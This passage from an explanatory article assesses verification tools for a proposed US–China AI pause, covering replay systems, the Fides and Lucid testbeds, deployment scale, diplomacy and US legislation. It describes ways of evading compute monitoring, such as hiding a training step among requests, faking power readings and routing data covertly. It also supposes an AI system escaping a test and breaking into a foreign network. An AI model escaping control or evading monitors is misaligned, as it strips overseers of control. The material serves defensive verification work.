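Lifland and his colleagues attribute their latest change to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. That estimate covers only one company, but a lasting speed-up of that size would also tighten the plan's schedule. Alexander says it would take one to two years to get the verification technology ready. At twice the old pace, models would improve as much in that time as they used to in two to four years.

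### How much of the verification program exists?

Amodo Design has graded the tasks needed for network taps and replay. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for these ideas, counts 17 tasks in Amodo's report. But it lists 18: four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. It probably counts one task twice.

The table gives the grades reported for some of these tasks in *Fides* and in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

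| Task | Why inspectors need it | Amodo's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Replay algorithms | To compare a repeated answer with the original | Active |
| Workarounds for rounding differences | To avoid mistaking ordinary rounding for cheating | Active |
| New network taps and bandwidth limits | To record or restrict traffic | Not started |
| Software that gives exactly the same answer every time | To leave a cheat no room for small changes | Not started |
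| Attacks on the replay system by hired experts | To find its weaknesses before a cheat does | Not started |
| Security of the replay server | To stop either side from rigging the result | Not on track |
| Checks that engineers installed the taps correctly | To make sure no cable goes around them | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | To detect tampering and secret connections | Not on track |
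| Blocking hidden signals | To keep secrets from leaking out | Not on track |
| Memory wipes | To erase progress toward a new model | Uncertain |

Researchers have made good progress on the algorithms, but much less on installing them in a real data center and defending them against an attacker. The list may understate progress on making models' calculations reproducible, since Thinking Machines and DeepSeek already do this for their own models. But inspectors would need it to work across every company's systems.

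*Fides* shows how much software alone can do. Its developers wrote code for parts of the program and tested it on simulated activity from AI chips. In one demonstration, a company hides a single training step among ordinary requests. One check has about a 46 percent chance of catching it, and ten checks raise that to more than 99.7 percent. But the developers generated both the honest activity and the cheating themselves, and they say their classifier isn't built to withstand a determined attacker. The demonstration therefore confirms the mathematics of random sampling but doesn't show that the system would catch a government.

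According to *Fides*, people could make some progress on 11 of the 17 tasks with software alone, while the other six are entirely physical. AI that writes code could speed up the first group considerably, but it would help much less with physical work such as checking thousands of cables in a building the other side controls.

#### Who is doing the work?

Amodo Design is building a trial replay system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Alexander has recommended grants to organizations working on such technology. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers. Cankaya has appealed for more people, especially those with experience in networking, hardware and security.

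The startup Lucid Computing is preparing a tougher test at a government-funded research institute in Europe. It will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, and the servers will keep doing their normal work. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded.

The institute's own team will then attack the equipment. They might replace its software, fake its power readings or send data through a hidden route. Lucid won't see the test plan beforehand, and before testing begins, both sides have to agree on how to publish the results so that Lucid can't hide a failure. The targets include estimating the chips' computing work to within 10 percent from their electricity use, and detecting whether anyone moves the chips without authorization.

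Lucid has a commercial interest in showing that its products work, but giving outsiders control of the tests is a good safeguard. The company admits that the result won't be "a treaty-grade verification stack". It says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it can't verify anything about undeclared chips.

### Could the tools be ready in two years?

One to two years seems plausible for basic tools if governments pay for a crash program, but unlikely at the present level of effort. Lucid allows 18 months to test one system on 16 chips, which would use up most of the two years before mass production began.

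Alexander's estimate also covers only developing the technology, not installing it everywhere. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If each chip did the work of five H100s, that would be 40 million chips, or about 550,000 racks of 72. Equipping every rack within a year would mean finishing about 1,500 a day, with inspectors from both countries watching. Governments could start with the largest data centers and switch off the rest until engineers reached them, but that would make the pause much more expensive.

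Money is less of an obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more. A government could easily afford this, but spending more can't shorten two years of testing to two months.

Simpler tools could be ready much sooner. Engineers might need only weeks to deploy software that limits traffic between racks. Inspectors could combine it with guards and surprise visits while better equipment was in development. Nuclear inspectors relied on methods like these. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how Americans spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah.

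But missiles are large and have to leave a factory through a gate, whereas someone can steal a model over a cable. A deal based on simple tools would therefore be weakest at the start, when AI is also least able to help with enforcement. Harack argues that near-term research and government policy can lower the cost of verifying an agreement and ease the security worries of those who would sign it. Much of that work could begin without anyone's permission.

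### What Washington and Beijing have done

The two governments are talking about AI, but they have announced nothing close to inspections of each other's data centers. In May 2024, officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a useful statement of principle, but neither side offered a way to check compliance.

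In November 2026, Trump said that he and Xi would pursue "joint guardrails" for AI in general. "Guardrails" could mean anything from an emergency phone line to limits on training. A president who wanted Plan A could propose it in such talks, but both leaders could also claim success without accepting any inspections.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to coordinate rules on AI and help developing countries benefit from it. The organization could one day give smaller countries a place to discuss a pause. But its members would mostly discuss how to spread AI, which wouldn't provide the restraint Plan A needs from the two leading countries. The US government would also be unlikely to let an organization based in Shanghai judge American companies.

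In December 2025, Trump said the US would loosen its export controls and let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Legal sales leave records that inspectors could later use, but they also weaken the American lead that, in the scenario, is supposed to persuade China to negotiate.

Smuggled chips are worse for a later deal because nobody knows where they are. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He also said Nvidia had complied with the controls. If he is right about the smuggling, some of the chips that Plan A's inspectors would need to find are now being moved to unknown locations.

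This may be why the plan's list of smaller steps, as Rodriguez and Cox report it, includes "enforcing or repealing export controls". A ban that people can evade keeps fewer chips out of China than strict enforcement would, and leaves more sales hidden than repeal would.

### The politics of stopping in America

Some members of Congress want to go much further than Plan A. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

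Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and wants the next Congress to make it a priority. This ban is closer to Plan A, which lets AI improve but forbids a rapid intelligence explosion. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause and a ban.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would need a definition that companies couldn't easily get around. AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so Congress would have to decide how much AI help to allow. It could limit how fast research may accelerate instead of listing forbidden uses of AI. Either version would apply only to companies under American law.

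Kokotajlo, who now favors regulating American companies first, told Lawfare that he may regret how the plan handles domestic regulation. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency act in 2027, but no other major regulation follows until the deal with China. He said there is a lot of demand for regulation at home whatever China does.

Kokotajlo has also become more open to Ngo's criticism that the plan strengthens the idea of a race with China. Ngo would rather reject that idea, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo said that "maybe he's right", but that the plan makes sense even for people who do see a race.

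In the scenario, both presidential candidates treat AI and China as a single problem by 2028. One commenter on the launch post doubts that politicians think this way, writing that most see the two as separate issues and find the idea of superintelligence absurd. The commenter adds that Washington has recently focused on Iran, Venezuela and Greenland, even though China is America's most important foreign policy challenge.

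This is a good reason to doubt the scenario's route to a deal, but not necessarily to doubt that American politicians will regulate AI. A candidate worried about jobs or children could support strict limits without accepting the argument about superintelligence. Those limits would help a later deal only if they covered frontier research, which a law about chatbots for children wouldn't do.

After Plan A came out, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. He found this very encouraging, because until then the companies had basically said they would follow Plan D. Amodo reports that on July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated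 AI development.

A company gives up very little by asking for tools, and it can keep racing while engineers build them. But the request makes it harder for the company to argue later that a slowdown is technically impossible.

### Smaller steps that would help a later pause

Friedman wants to begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections, while Kokotajlo wants a sweeping deal within a few years. Both could support some of the same first steps. Even the critical *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises part of the plan's incremental program.

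Verification research is the easiest place to start, because the results would be useful for many kinds of agreement. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests, but it didn't take effect until 1990, after they had agreed on how to check compliance. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to defeat each other's monitoring equipment on a small group of chips. They would learn which methods both sides trusted before either government had to depend on them.

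Reporting compute would make hidden chips easier to find later, and good records could add years to a pause. A project with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need about eight years longer than one with 1.5 million, according to the rough calculation used for secret projects. Records would help most if they started early, because the estimate of hidden chips in AI 2040: Plan A assumes that China begins diverting them only a year before the deal.

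China, however, might see chip tracking as spying. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking features and security holes in its H20 chips. Companies in both countries could start by reporting their chip purchases to their own governments, which could exchange the records if they reached a deal.

The plan's incremental list also includes a limit on how companies use their chips, such as allowing no more than 20 percent for research and development and keeping the rest for customers. In the scenario, about half of the world's AI chips go to research and development in 2029, so this limit would cut research compute by a factor of 2.5. By Larsen's estimate, an intelligence explosion would then go about half as fast. Kokotajlo told Lawfare his guess is that compute matters less than that, in which case the explosion would slow by about a third.

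Companies could soon make up for the cut by buying more chips. If their computing power grew fivefold a year, as it does in the scenario's early 2030s, they would regain the lost research compute in about seven months. The rule would help a pause more by providing practical experience, since regulators would have to learn to tell research from serving customers in real data centers, and companies would have to install equipment to show which one their chips were doing.

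A crisis hotline would help with accidents as well as cheating. The July incident makes it easy to imagine an American AI system escaping from a test and breaking into a Chinese network. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. Technical officials on both sides could use the hotline to explain what had happened and help stop it. They could later use it to handle questions about failed inspections, although a government that had decided to cheat could also use it to lie.

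Shared evaluations would prepare the two countries to enforce the rising ceiling on capability, which requires them to agree on how capable a model is. They could start with open-weight models, which both can download and test without revealing any secrets. If American and Chinese evaluators got different results, they could find out why before anything important depended on them. It would be harder to let outsiders measure the speed of research inside companies, and to publish enough for the other country to believe the results.

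Two other items on the list would need no cooperation from China. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make it safer for an employee to report a hidden data center or a forbidden training run. Hiring more AI experts into government would help regulators keep up with new research.

Kokotajlo would also like officials to test their plans in war games, as armed forces routinely do. He told Lawfare that before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese ran an exercise in which the person playing the Americans had their fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know the Japanese fleet was coming, and then lost the real battle in much the same way. In a war game about the AI deal, one team could be assigned solely to break the deal without getting caught.
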